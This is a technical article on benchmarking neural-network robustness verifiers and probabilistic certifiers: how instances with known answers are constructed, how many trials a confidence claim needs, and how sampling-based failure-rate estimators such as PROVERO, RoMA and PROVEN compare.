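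In the satisfiable half, the counterexamples are isolated corners of the box, so the instances are not robust even though their uniform violation rate is zero in exact arithmetic. On all of these instances, a certificate of a low violation rate is therefore true, even though a certificate that no counterexample exists would be false.

Four verifiers solved all 100 instances. The organizers did not yet score tools against the known answers, but plan to explore doing so.

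### Robust by construction

VeriStress-GT, the test suite of Troxell and colleagues, instead builds robust instances. One of its nine constructors is the exact-radius method, and seven others rely on short proofs.

One of these uses paired activations. For each pair, the designer chooses a direction w and a number γ > 0. Two units compute

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

In each pair, z₁ and z₂ add up to 2γ at every x, so the larger one is at least γ. The pair's score is max(0, z₁, z₂). The correct class's score is the lowest of the pair scores, and every other class's score is 0, so the margin is at least the smallest γ, inside and outside the box.

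The instance is difficult when γ is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. Each unit in a pair can then be off somewhere in the box, but both are never off at once, and a verifier that bounds the units separately can't rule that out. For example, with two inputs, x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 0.5, γ = 0.1, and two pairs with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the exact minimum margin is 0.1, but interval arithmetic applied layer by layer gives a lower bound of −2.2.

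Instances that are hard for verifiers can be easy for probabilistic certifiers that use sampling. Here the score of a pair equals γ + |w·(x − x₀)|, so the margin is lowest at x₀ and it is positive for every sample.

Another constructor collapses the box to a point. For each coordinate x, the first layers compute

t + max(0, l − x) + max(0, x − h)

where l and h enclose the range of that coordinate in the box. Both maxima are zero inside the box, so the output is t. The rest of the network receives the same numbers for every point in the box, its scores are constant there, and running it once gives the exact minimum margin. The designer can attach a network of any size.

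Troxell and colleagues varied the depth from 1 to 50 layers, and four of their five verifiers proved all five instances, in under six seconds on average. The instance is an awkward special case for a certifier that fits a probability model to sampled margins, because all the sampled margins are equal.

The other five short proofs work as follows:

- In corner instances, the rivals' scores are convex functions of the inputs, so they peak at a corner of the box, and the designer can check every corner.
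- In contractive convolutional networks, each layer shrinks differences between inputs by a fixed factor.
- In paired-bias convolutional networks, the score of the right class adds up differences between two ReLUs that share an input but have different offsets. These differences are never negative.
- Two constructors for attention layers bound how far the layer's output can move within the box.

### Five verifiers on 225 robust instances

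Troxell and colleagues generated 225 instances and gave each verifier 600 seconds per instance. The correct answer was always "robust".

| Verifier | "Robust" | "Not robust" (false) | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

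Three tools gave the eight false answers. Many such answers came from the numerical tolerances described earlier, especially at 0.999 times the exact radius. If all eight labels are right, Marabou was wrong in about 4% of the cases where it gave a definite answer.

None of the 225 instances could produce a false "robust" result. To test for such results, Troxell and colleagues set ε above the exact radius. This exposed the programming error mentioned earlier, which was in a verifier they do not name. An instance is not robust if any rival class can win somewhere in the box, so a verifier has to check every rival. In one optional optimization step, the program returned only the result for the last rival it checked, so it could return "robust" even when an earlier one could win. If only one of four rivals can win and the order is random, the result is wrong three times in four. The corrected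 program returns "not robust" as soon as it finds a rival that can win, and "robust" only after it has ruled out all of them.

Planted instances reveal only the errors that their design allows. For example, SoundnessBench's original networks could not have triggered this bug because they have only two classes, and so only one rival class.

### Measuring how hard an instance is

Troxell and colleagues also propose five measures of difficulty, which they call a difficulty profile. The toy network from the earlier sections, with ε = 0.3, has the following values.

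| Measure | How to compute it | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | Lowest margin among random points in the box | Slightly above the exact minimum, 1.7 |
| Relative interval gap | Smallest sampled margin minus the interval lower bound, divided by the size of the smallest sampled margin | About 4.2 |
| Unstable fraction | Share of ReLUs whose input can change sign, according to interval arithmetic | 1/3 |
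| Local complexity | Logarithm of the number of distinct gradients among the samples, after rounding | ln 2, about 0.7 |
| Effective gradient dimension | Squared sum of the gradient's absolute entries divided by the sum of their squares, averaged over the samples | About 1.35 |

The last measure is near 1 when the margin depends on one input and near r when it depends equally on r inputs.

The profile helps explain time-outs. Sixteen instances in an older benchmark of digit classifiers have interval gaps above 200,000, far above the rest, so loose bounds are the likely obstacle. In another benchmark, at most two of the five verifiers could prove each of seven instances, and all seven have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. Troxell and colleagues do not claim that the five measures fully explain running time.

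The five measures were chosen to predict when verifiers struggle, and the profile they give is a poor guide for sampling methods. Sampling results depend on the size of the failing region, which none of the measures captures. On a SoundnessBench instance, the smallest sampled margin would almost certainly be positive, as if the instance were robust.

### Polynomial networks with exact radii

A polynomial network replaces the ReLU with a power such as t² or t³. Each class score is then a polynomial in the inputs, so the points where two classes tie form a surface defined by a polynomial equation. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses this equation to compute the exact robustness radius in Euclidean distance.

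At the nearest tie between class c and a rival, the line from x₀ meets the surface of ties at a right angle. With n inputs, this condition and the tie give n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Homotopy continuation starts from a similar system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into this one, and follows every solution along the way. It finds all isolated solutions, including complex ones, so the closest real solution is the nearest tie on the whole surface. The program repeats this for each rival and keeps the smallest distance. For each rival it can ignore the other classes, because any class that overtook c on the way would have tied with c closer to x₀.

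For example, suppose the margin is m(a, b) = 4 − a² − 4b² and x₀ = (0, 0). The ties form an ellipse, and the equations have four solutions, (±2, 0) and (0, ±1). The exact Euclidean radius is 1.

A Euclidean radius r does not always determine whether a box is robust. With n inputs, a box is robust if its half-width is below r/√n, because its corners are closer than r. A box of half-width r or more is not robust, because it contains the nearest tie. In the example these limits are 0.71 and 1, and the exact limit for a box is 0.89. With 100 inputs, the upper limit is ten times the lower one. The number of solutions to follow can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is limited to small networks.

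Troxell and colleagues use a different method for polynomial instances with 50 or 100 inputs. They find a tie point p by solving the polynomial along a random line, place x₀ so that it differs from p by 0.02 in every coordinate, and set ε slightly below 0.02. The box then excludes p, but another part of the surface might still pass through it. They therefore run an optimizer from 50 random starts to look for a tie inside the box, and discard the instance if the optimizer comes close to one. This search doesn't prove that the box contains no tie, so the robustness of the 22 polynomial instances is no better established than that of instances that have survived an attack, despite the words "provably robust" in the paper's title.

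The same recipe can also produce an instance that is certain to be non-robust. If ε is slightly above 0.02, the box contains p, so the instance is not robust regardless of where the rest of the surface lies.

### Splitting neurons without changing the answer

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen published a tool in 2025, Relusplitter, that makes an existing instance harder without changing the function that the network computes. According to Ladner and colleagues, it does so by destabilizing stable neurons, that is, ReLUs whose input never changes sign inside the box. A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any number k,

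t = max(0, t − k) − max(0, k − t) + k

In the toy network at ε = 0.3, the input of u ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, so u is always active. Rewriting that input with k = 1 adds two ReLUs that can both change state inside the box. The margin is the same at every point, but the verifier now has three undecided ReLUs instead of one.

The competition's 2026 benchmark of this kind has 120 instances made from four older benchmarks, including some original instances left unmodified. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, proving 96 robust and finding counterexamples for the other 24. The simpler tool SuperSimple found counterexamples for the same 24 but proved only 28 instances robust.

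Splitting preserves the original answer, so the new label is only as reliable as the old one. The original and split networks compute the same function only in exact arithmetic, since adding and subtracting k changes the rounding. A certifier that only runs the network on samples should therefore give the same results for both, except for differences due to randomness and rounding. If the results differ by more than that, the certifier's code probably has a bug.

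### Which constructions can expose a false certificate

A certificate of robustness can be false only if the instance is not robust. Robust instances show how over-cautious a certifier is, measured by how often it declines to certify them.

| Construction | True answer | What the label rests on | Can expose a false "robust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted points, SoundnessBench | Not robust | Running the network at the planted point | Yes |
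| Unplanted instances, SoundnessBench | Unknown | Nothing, unless a verifier proves one | No |
| Satisfiable formulas, SAT ReLU | Not robust | A satisfying assignment | Yes |
| Unsatisfiable formulas, SAT ReLU | Robust | Logic | No |
| Seven short-proof constructors, VeriStress-GT | Robust | The proofs | No |
| Exact radius, ε above it | Not robust | A counterexample at the radius | Yes |
| Exact radius, ε below it | Robust | An optimizer or algebraic solver | No |
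| Neuron splitting | Same as the original | The original label | Only if the original is not robust |

A robust instance can still show that a certificate is wrong if the certificate gives a numerical lower bound on the margin. In the paired-activation example, the minimum margin is exactly 0.1, so a certifier that reports a lower bound of 0.2 is wrong, even though its verdict of "robust" is right.

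Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Troxell and colleagues tested a probabilistic certifier. The closest test was the 2026 competition, where three entrants had modes based on sampling or probabilistic guarantees. On SoundnessBench, n2v found 14 counterexamples and never returned "robust". NNV has no row in the results, which normally means it timed out on every instance, and SobolBox did not enter. On SAT ReLU, n2v and NNV found all 50 counterexamples, SobolBox found 49, and none of the three returned "robust". The results therefore include no probabilistic certificate on an instance with a built-in counterexample.

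### Do planted cases resemble trained networks?

SoundnessBench's original networks are small and artificial, with 10 to 75 inputs, and Zhou and colleagues trained each one on 20 random points with random labels. The researchers compare the approach to fuzzing, in which programmers feed software strange inputs to trigger bugs. Resemblance to real networks matters little for finding bugs. The pooling error, for example, would have affected any network with the same kind of pooling layer, regardless of its training.

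Resemblance to real networks matters more when testing a probabilistic certifier, because such a certifier can fail without having a bug. A method that estimates the minimum margin from samples assumes that the samples contain some information about the minimum, but a planted pocket is designed not to show up in them. The method may therefore call nearly every planted instance robust, whatever its stated confidence. That would prove that its guarantee does not hold for all networks, but not show how often the guarantee fails on networks that people use.

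Ordinary networks might also contain such pockets. Troxell and colleagues observe that attacks often find counterexamples quickly when an instance is not robust, but this covers only the instances known to be non-robust. An instance with a well-hidden pocket would remain unsettled and would not be counted among them.

A compromise is to take a normally trained network, compute its exact radius at some input, and set ε slightly above it. The failures then fill a part of the box that the tester can make as small as needed. In the toy network, the failing share falls from 1/84 at ε = 0.4 to 1/3,024 at ε = 0.35, where a certifier that draws 459 uniform points misses every failure in about 86% of runs. This method works only for networks that a complete verifier can handle. Planted instances cover failures too rare to find this way, and how many of each kind the test needs depends on how small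 an error rate it must detect.

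## How many instances and runs a comparison needs

A test that finds no false certificates may have been too small to find any. The number of points the certifier draws from each perturbation region limits which failures it can detect, and the number of trials the tester runs limits how low an error rate the test can confirm.

### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose that the network fails on a fraction v of the region and that the certifier draws points uniformly. One point misses the failures with probability 1 − v. The draws are independent, so all n points miss with probability

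(1 − v)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nv)

The approximation works for small v because ln(1 − v) is then close to −v. The product nv is the expected number of failing points in the certifier's sample. A 99% chance of drawing at least one requires e^(−nv) ≤ 0.01, so nv must be at least 4.6.

Marzari and colleagues draw 350,000 points in their main experiments, at a stated confidence of 99%. Suppose the failures fill a smaller box inside the region, one tenth as wide on every axis. With d inputs, the smaller box takes up a fraction v = 0.1^d of the region's volume. With 5 inputs, v is 0.00001, so an average of 3.5 sampled points fall in the box, and the probability that none do is e^(−3.5), about 3%. With 16 inputs, v is 10⁻¹⁶ and the sample almost certainly misses the box. Reducing the probability of a miss to 3% would then take 3.5 × 10¹⁶ points.

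We can also fix the chance of a hit at 99% and solve for w, the width of the failing box as a share of the region's width. This gives w^d = 4.6/350,000, so w = 0.0000132^(1/d). The table applies both calculations to the four competition benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Chance that 350,000 points miss a box one tenth as wide | Width that gives a 99% chance of a hit |
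|---|---|---|---|
| TllVerifyBench, small synthetic networks | 2 | Practically 0 | 0.4% |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 3% | 11% |
| CIFAR biasfield, distorted photographs | 16 | Practically 100% | 50% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 9,408 | Practically 100% | 99.9% |

A certifier's lack of errors on ACAS Xu does not show that it will be correct on image classifiers. ACAS Xu networks have only 5 inputs, so the certifier's samples had a fair chance of landing in a failing box. In an image classifier with 9,408 inputs, the samples would miss the box even if it were 99% as wide as the region on every axis.

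A miss does not always lead to a false certificate. Marzari and colleagues estimate the range of values at each neuron from samples, add a correction, and then compute a bound on the margin that has some slack of its own. The slack may make up for what the samples missed, but nobody has shown that it does so 99% of the time.

They chose 350,000 by increasing the sample size on the 16-input benchmark until the estimated ranges changed by less than 0.001 on average. But estimates can stop changing much while they are still far from the true maximum. For example, if a neuron adds up its inputs, each between −1 and 1, its true maximum equals the number of inputs. The highest of 350,000 samples is typically about 4.6 with 5 inputs, 10 with 16 inputs, and 258 with 9,408 inputs. In the last case, going from 300,000 to 350,000 samples raises the highest sample by only about 2.

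### Trials needed to test a 99% claim

The same formula gives the size of the test. Let p be the probability that the certifier calls a non-robust instance robust. In N independent trials, it makes no such error with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a clean result would be a surprise. The largest p that still gives a clean result 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

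After N trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N when N is large. Cohen and colleagues use the same calculation inside their certifier. If all n noisy copies of an image get the same class, they take α^(1/n) as the lower bound on that class's probability, with confidence 1 − α.

Confirming an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 trials with no errors, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

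| Clean trials on non-robust instances | Error rate the test can rule out, 95% confidence | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Above 12% | Instances found non-robust in the four benchmarks above |
| 59 | Above 5% | Needed for a 95% claim |
| 206 | Above 1.4% | Planted instances in SoundnessBench |
| 299 | Above 1% | Needed for a 99% claim |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | Needed for α = 0.001 |

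A certifier can meet its guarantee and still fail this test. One that errs exactly 1% of the time, the most the guarantee allows, has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without an error, and the chance rises to 74% if it errs 0.1% of the time. A tester who expects an occasional error can allow for it with more trials, 473 if the rule permits one false certificate and 628 if it permits two. The tester has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

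Seven or more false certificates in 299 trials are good evidence against the claim, because a true error rate of 1% would produce that many only about 3% of the time. A count from one to six is inconclusive. If the true error rate is 3%, 299 trials will produce seven or more false certificates about 80% of the time.

These figures assume independent trials, but instances that share a network are rarely independent. Zhou and colleagues planted up to ten counterexamples in each network, and the verifiers' errors clustered by network. With activation splitting, α,β-CROWN wrongly certified every planted instance on two networks and none on the other 23 networks with planted instances. If we count networks instead of instances, 25 trials without an error would rule out only error rates above 11%.

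One remedy is to draw the instances at random from a fixed list. The draws are then independent, but the result applies only to the networks on the list. A retrained copy of a listed network counts as a new network, since Le and Cao found that certified robustness varies greatly between copies trained from different random seeds.

### Many seeds or many instances

Running the certifier 299 times on one non-robust instance, with fresh random numbers each time, tests a different claim than running it once on each of 299 instances.

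α bounds the probability of error over the random draws on a fixed instance, so repeated runs on one instance test the guarantee as stated, but only for that instance. If the certifier errs on half its runs there, a few runs will probably reveal it.

One run on each of N instances measures the average error rate p̄ across them. If pᵢ is the error rate on instance i, the chance of seeing no errors is the product of the N terms (1 − pᵢ). A product of non-negative numbers with a given average is largest when they are equal, so this chance is at most (1 − p̄)ᴺ. The 299-trial calculation therefore still holds if the rates differ, but it bounds p̄, not the largest pᵢ.

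A certifier's average error rate can be much lower than its error rate on a particular instance. Suppose that a certifier errs every time on one of 1,000 non-robust instances and never on the others. Its average error rate is 0.1%, well within a 99% claim, and a random selection of 299 instances leaves out the bad one 70% of the time. The low average doesn't help a user whose input resembles the bad instance, and the certifier has still broken its guarantee, because it is wrong on that instance with probability 1 when the guarantee allows at most 0.01.

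Cohen and colleagues also derive a correction for the approximate accuracy that they report over a whole test set. Suppose that the certifier returns certificates on Y of m images, and that some of them are false. If α holds on every image, the expected number of false certificates is at most α times the number of images that do not deserve one. A standard inequality (Bernstein's) limits how far bad luck can push the count above that. Subtracting both from Y gives a lower bound on the true share of correct and robust images, which holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

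true share ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

With α = 0.001, ρ = 0.05 and 10,000 images, a reported 61% becomes a lower bound of 60.9%. With 500 images, a reported 46% becomes a lower bound of 45.4%. The correction is small, but it assumes that α holds on each image, so it can't be used to check whether α is right.

Repeated runs are slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one small photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds for a larger one. At those speeds, the 2,995 runs that α = 0.001 requires would take about 12 hours for the small photograph and almost four days for the larger one. A faster design starts with one run on each of many instances, then repeats the runs only on those that produced a false certificate. The repeats need fresh random numbers, and the tester must leave out the first run because the instance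 was selected for that run's false certificate.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer belongs in one cell of a table with two columns for the truth.

| Certifier's answer | Instance is not robust | Instance is robust |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust" | **False certificate** | Correct certificate |
| "Not robust", with a valid counterexample | Correct refutation | Impossible, so the label is wrong |
| "Not robust", without one | Right, but unsupported | **Missed certificate**, wrong answer |
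| Unknown, time-out or crash | **Unknown** | **Missed certificate**, no answer |

Only the non-robust instances, in the left column, can test the confidence level. A benchmark with 1,000 instances of which 30 are non-robust has N = 30, so even if a certifier certifies none of those 30, the result rules out only error rates above 9.5%. The robust instances of Troxell and colleagues don't count toward N. They fill the right column, which shows how often a certifier is too cautious to certify a robust instance.

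Some published scores combine outcomes that should be counted separately. Marzari and colleagues report "verified accuracy", the share of all instances that a tool calls robust, so a false certificate raises the score as much as a true one. *BaB-prob* (2025) compares its method, which splits a probabilistic question into cases, with two incomplete verifiers, PROVEN and one based on semidefinite programming. It counts an incomplete verifier's answer as a success only if it matches the answer of a verifier the paper treats as sound and complete. This is stricter, but wrong answers and missing answers both count as failures, so the success rate doesn't show how often a tool was wrong.

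Missed certificates also depend on the number of samples. The simple certifier from the first section draws 459 points and certifies a violation rate of at most 1% if none of them fails. On an instance whose true rate is 0.5%, that certificate would be correct, but the certifier issues it only about 10% of the time, since 0.995⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.10. To issue it 90% of the time with the same α of 1%, a certifier needs about 4,000 draws and a rule that tolerates about 25 failures among them. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) argues that, in general, the user should first set the acceptable probabilities of a wrong certificate and a wrong refusal, then derive the number of samples from them.

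### What a preliminary attack hides

Many verifiers run an attack first and start the compute-intensive part only if the attack fails. Marzari and colleagues do the same, so their sampling step never runs on instances where the attack succeeds. Those instances are correctly refuted, but they provide no evidence about the stated 99% because the statistics weren't used to reach the answer.

If the attack finds counterexamples on a share q of the N non-robust instances, only N(1 − q) trials reach the statistical step. With q = 90%, the tester needs 2,990 non-robust instances to get 299 useful trials. The 24 instances in the table above therefore give at most 24 useful trials, and the real number may be close to zero.

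The attack can also make a bad statistical step look good. Suppose the attack solves 95% of the non-robust instances and the statistical step wrongly certifies half of the rest. The whole program then gives false certificates on 2.5% of the non-robust instances, which may seem tolerable. But users want certificates for the instances that the attack can't solve, and the program wrongly certifies half of the non-robust ones among them.

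The tester should therefore run the certifier with its attack switched off and count false certificates on all the non-robust instances. This also gives an upper limit on the complete program's error rate, if nothing else changes, because the attack can only remove non-robust instances before they reach the statistical step. A second set of runs with the attack on shows how much of the tool's performance comes from the attack.

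Some tools don't let users switch the attack off. The tester then needs instances that the attack fails on, such as planted ones, and has to count how many remain for each tool separately. On the planted instances in Zhou and colleagues' sigmoid networks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for about 65% with input splitting (averaged over two networks) and for none with activation splitting.

### Budgets, settings and many tests

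Each tool should get the same amount of time on the same machine. For certifiers that sample, the tester should also record the number of network evaluations, because a faster graphics card can draw more samples in that time, which leads to fewer misses.

Run times can also be understated if the clock stops before the graphics card has finished, a common mistake because programs hand work to the card and carry on without waiting. This may have happened in Marzari and colleagues' test of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and layers of 1,024 units. They report that sampling 350,000 points takes about a thousandth of a second. The first layer alone needs about 280 billion multiplications for those points, and doing them in that time would take more than ten times the peak rate of the card they used.

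The tester should choose the settings on separate instances and fix them before the test. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' certifier uses 100 draws to guess the most common class and 100,000 fresh draws to estimate its probability. Marzari and colleagues, however, chose their sample size on the 16-input benchmark and then reported results on the same benchmark.

Choosing the best of several settings after testing them can invalidate the stated confidence level. Suppose a tester tries ten settings, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate sets of 299 non-robust instances. Each setting has about a 5% chance of showing no errors, so the chance that at least one shows none is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. The standard correction divides the 5% allowance by the number of tests, because the chance of at least one false pass is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. With ten tests, each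 gets 0.5%, and the number of trials per setting rises from 299 to ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, rounded up to 528. The increase is modest because the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

The same correction applies inside a certifier that makes many estimates. The method of Marzari and colleagues estimates a lower and an upper limit for each of m neurons, and each estimate may fail with probability p, so the overall confidence is at least 1 − 2mp. For their 16-input benchmark, with about 45,000 neurons, 99% confidence requires a p of about one in nine million. In one experiment on digit classifiers, they set p = 0.01 and describe the result as at least 99% confidence. With 1,024 neurons or more, their formula gives a negative number at that p, so it provides no guarantee.

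Their weaker guarantee, for a share R of the region, has a similar problem. By the miss formula, the chance that more than a share s of the region falls below the lowest sampled value is (1 − s)ⁿ. To cover m neurons at once with overall confidence ψ, they allow each neuron a share (1 − R)/m and a confidence of ψ^(1/m), which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

For 45,000 neurons, ψ = 99% and R = 99.9%, this is about 690 million points per neuron. With 350,000 points, the shares of the region that the neurons may miss add up to more than 100%, so the guarantee covers nothing. The 99% confidence claim on that benchmark therefore depends entirely on the extreme-value correction.

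When the program splits the region, it draws new samples for every subregion but reports the confidence of a single estimate for the final answer. If a counterexample exists, a false certificate requires an error in at least one of the subregions that contain it, from the full box down to the last split. After 20 splits there are 21 of these, so if each estimate has up to a 1% chance of error, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 21%. The true figure may be far lower, but the proof no longer guarantees 99% confidence.

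### A small protocol

The following design compares two certifiers that both claim, with 99% confidence, that no counterexample exists. It uses digit classifiers small enough for a complete verifier to check.

1. **Fix the settings.** Tune both certifiers on 50 instances that play no further part. Write down the versions, sample sizes, precision, machine, random seeds and a time limit of 100 seconds.
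2. **Build the non-robust instances.** List 20 classifiers and the test images that each classifies correctly, and draw 368 pairs of a classifier and an image at random. Compute the exact radius for each pair, set ε 5% above it, and confirm the counterexample by running the network. Replace pairs that the verifier can't settle and report how many there were. The number 368 is ln 0.025 / ln 0.99, rounded up, because two certifiers share the 5% allowance.
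3. **Build the robust instances.** Take 100 of the same pairs with ε 10% below the exact radius. Mix them with the others and hide the labels from the people who run the certifiers.
4. **Run each certifier once per instance.** Run all 468 instances with the attack off, then the 368 non-robust ones again with the attack on. For two certifiers this makes 1,672 runs.
5. **Apply the rule for the average.** With the attack off, no false certificate in 368 trials confirms an average error rate of at most 1%. Nine or more refute it. If the count is from one to eight, report it as undecided.
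6. **Repeat runs on single instances.** For each certifier, choose up to 25 instances that produced a false certificate, and make up the number with random others if there are fewer. Run each one 20 times with fresh seeds and the attack off, which adds 1,000 runs. Three or more false certificates in 20 refute the guarantee for that instance. If the guarantee holds, this happens with probability of about 0.1%, or about 5% across all 50 instances.
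7. **Report the counts separately.** Give the false certificates, missed certificates and unknowns for each certifier, and the number of instances that the attack solved. With 100 robust instances, the missed share is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

The test takes 2,672 runs, or at most 74 hours on one machine, plus the time to compute the exact radii. The result applies to the 20 listed classifiers and to inputs of that size. Testing a claim about larger images requires a separate set of 368 non-robust instances.

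## Checking estimated failure rates against exact ones

To check a certificate that the network fails on at most a share κ of the region, the tester has to know the actual violation rate, or at least which side of κ it lies on. For the toy network, the rate under uniform sampling at half-widths between 0.341 and 0.5 is

(41 − 14/ε)² / 3024

This gives the rates from the earlier sections, 1/84 (1.19%) at ε = 0.4 and 1/3,024 (0.033%) at ε = 0.35. Trained networks have no such formula, so researchers either estimate the rate or compute guaranteed bounds on it.

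### Counting failures in a sample

If none of n random points fails, the failure rate is below 1 − α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For a million points and α = 1%, this bound is 4.6 in a million. If some points fail, the binomial distribution gives a higher bound. In the toy network at ε = 0.4, a sample of 10,000 points contains about 119 failures, which gives a 99% upper bound of about 1.5%. If plain sampling gives false certificates at a rate above α, the code has a bug or the points are not independent.

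*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that adapts the number of samples it draws to the network. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "Yes" if the violation rate is at most θ and "No" if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. There is no guarantee for rates between those two values.

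PROVERO runs a series of tests, each distinguishing a low failure rate from a higher one. It starts with pairs of rates that are far apart, because these need few draws, and halves the distance whenever a test is inconclusive. The last test compares θ with θ + η and needs the most draws. Each test gets an equal share of δ, so the whole series keeps the stated confidence.

Scoring the answers requires taking the tolerance η into account. In one experiment, Baluta and colleagues set θ to 0.01% and η to 0.1 percentage points, so a "Yes" supports only the claim that the rate is at most 0.11%. A "Yes" is therefore not a false certificate even if the exact rate is 0.1%, ten times θ.

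At these settings, PROVERO used about 80,000 draws per image, 687 times fewer than the 55 million required by a direct use of Chernoff's inequality. Much of this reduction comes from the looseness of the Chernoff bound. Under the binomial distribution, a fixed sample of 10,600 draws would meet both guarantees if the test returned "Yes" for four or fewer failures. Adapting the number of draws to the results helps more when θ and θ + η are close together and the true failure rate is far from both. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1 percentage points and a true rate of 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws, while a fixed sample needs about two million.

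Baluta and colleagues checked PROVERO against ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, on 33 digit classifiers. Wherever ERAN proved an instance robust, PROVERO also returned "Yes". This check could have shown PROVERO wrongly refusing to certify a robust instance, but it could not have revealed false certificates, because "Yes" is always correct for a robust instance.

### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling needs about ten billion draws to see a single failure if the rate is 10⁻¹⁰. Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s, to reach such failures in stages. The program draws 10,000 random points and keeps the 10% with the lowest margins. It copies these until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy 1,000 random steps, rejecting any step that would raise the margin above the level reached so far. It repeats the selection, copying and moving until the margins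 reach zero. The estimated failure rate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage.

In the toy network at ε = 0.4, a tenth of the box has a margin below about 3.66. Of that tenth, 11.9% fails, so the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.119 = 1.19%, which is correct. Two stages are enough here. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about ten stages of ten million network evaluations each, or about 100 million in total, which is a hundredth of what plain sampling needs for one expected failure.

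If the network never fails, the margins keep falling without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate drops below a preset minimum and return a rate of zero. In one of their experiments the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹). The estimate has no stated confidence level. It is unbiased if the points at each stage are a perfect random sample of the region below the current level, but a finite random walk only approximates such a sample.

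The method was tested on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already classified 500 properties of this network, 172 as non-robust and 328 as robust.

| Method | Non-robust properties missed | Robust properties wrongly refuted | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 0 of 172 | 0 of 328 | About 3 seconds |
| Plain sampling, 10 billion draws | 8 of 172 | 0 of 328 | About 3 minutes |

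Neither method could have made an error on the 328 robust properties, because both report a violation only after finding a counterexample, so the evidence comes from the other 172. If these were independent trials, zero misses would rule out a miss rate above 1.7%, but they all concern one network. Plain sampling with ten billion draws also found violations in 164 of them and missed only eight.

These results test the verdicts, and there is less evidence on the estimated rates. Webb and colleagues compared their splitting estimates with plain sampling, which is reliable here only for rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The two agreed closely, although keeping a larger share of the points at each stage of splitting introduced some bias. The eight rarest properties had no reference values to compare with. Thirty repeated runs gave almost identical estimates, but if the random walks tend to miss part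 of the failing region, they will miss it in every run.

On a larger network, an image classifier with about two million parameters, the splitting estimates matched those from plain sampling with five million draws. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour for plain sampling. This comparison also covers only failures common enough for plain sampling to find.

### Fitting a normal curve

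RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Natan Levy and Guy Katz published in 2021, estimates the failure rate from the distribution of the network's confidence scores. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) describes the steps. RoMA draws thousands of random perturbations and records the network's confidence in the strongest wrong class for each. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a Box–Cox power transformation and tests again. Finally, it fits a normal curve and calculates the share of its area beyond the point at which the wrong class would win.

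The toy network shows that fitting a normal curve to the margin can underestimate the failure rate. We treat the network's single output as the margin. At ε = 0.4, it has a mean of 5.70 and a standard deviation of 1.84 over the box. A normal curve with these values puts 0.1% of its area below zero, but the true violation rate is 1.19%, about twelve times higher, because the margin has a longer tail toward failure than the curve does.

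With thousands of samples, RoMA's normality test would probably reject this fit. The test is much less informative about rare failures. In a sample of 1,000 points from a normal distribution, the most extreme value is typically a little over three standard deviations from the mean, so estimates of failure rates below about one in a thousand depend on the curve keeping the same shape beyond the data.

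The assumption that scores are normally distributed often fails in practice. Levy and colleagues replaced words in sentences with similar ones and measured how two versions of a language model classified the sentiment. The scores were normally distributed for 81.6% of the 1,821 test sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other. For the remaining sentences, the calculation has no theoretical guarantee.

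### Combining linear bounds with a noise model

In its basic form, PROVEN (Weng et al., 2019) draws no samples. It uses the straight-line bounds described earlier to find a linear function g that never exceeds the margin in the box. The network is right wherever g is positive, so the probability that g is zero or less is an upper bound on the violation rate. Because g is linear, that probability is easy to calculate for Gaussian noise.

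For the toy network at ε = 0.4, the best limits on the third ReLU give

g(a, b) = −5.22a + 7.78b − 4.98

This function is zero or negative on 11.1% of the box, so PROVEN's argument shows that the violation rate is at most 11.1% under uniform sampling. The true rate is 1.19%, so the bound is correct but about nine times too high. It could support a certificate for κ = 15% but not for κ = 5%, although the true rate is below both.

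PROVEN's certificates are probabilistic because the input noise is random. The bound itself always holds if the linear function is valid and the noise follows the stated distribution. A false certificate would therefore indicate a bug, a rounding problem or the wrong noise model, and a tester could show it without hundreds of repeated runs.

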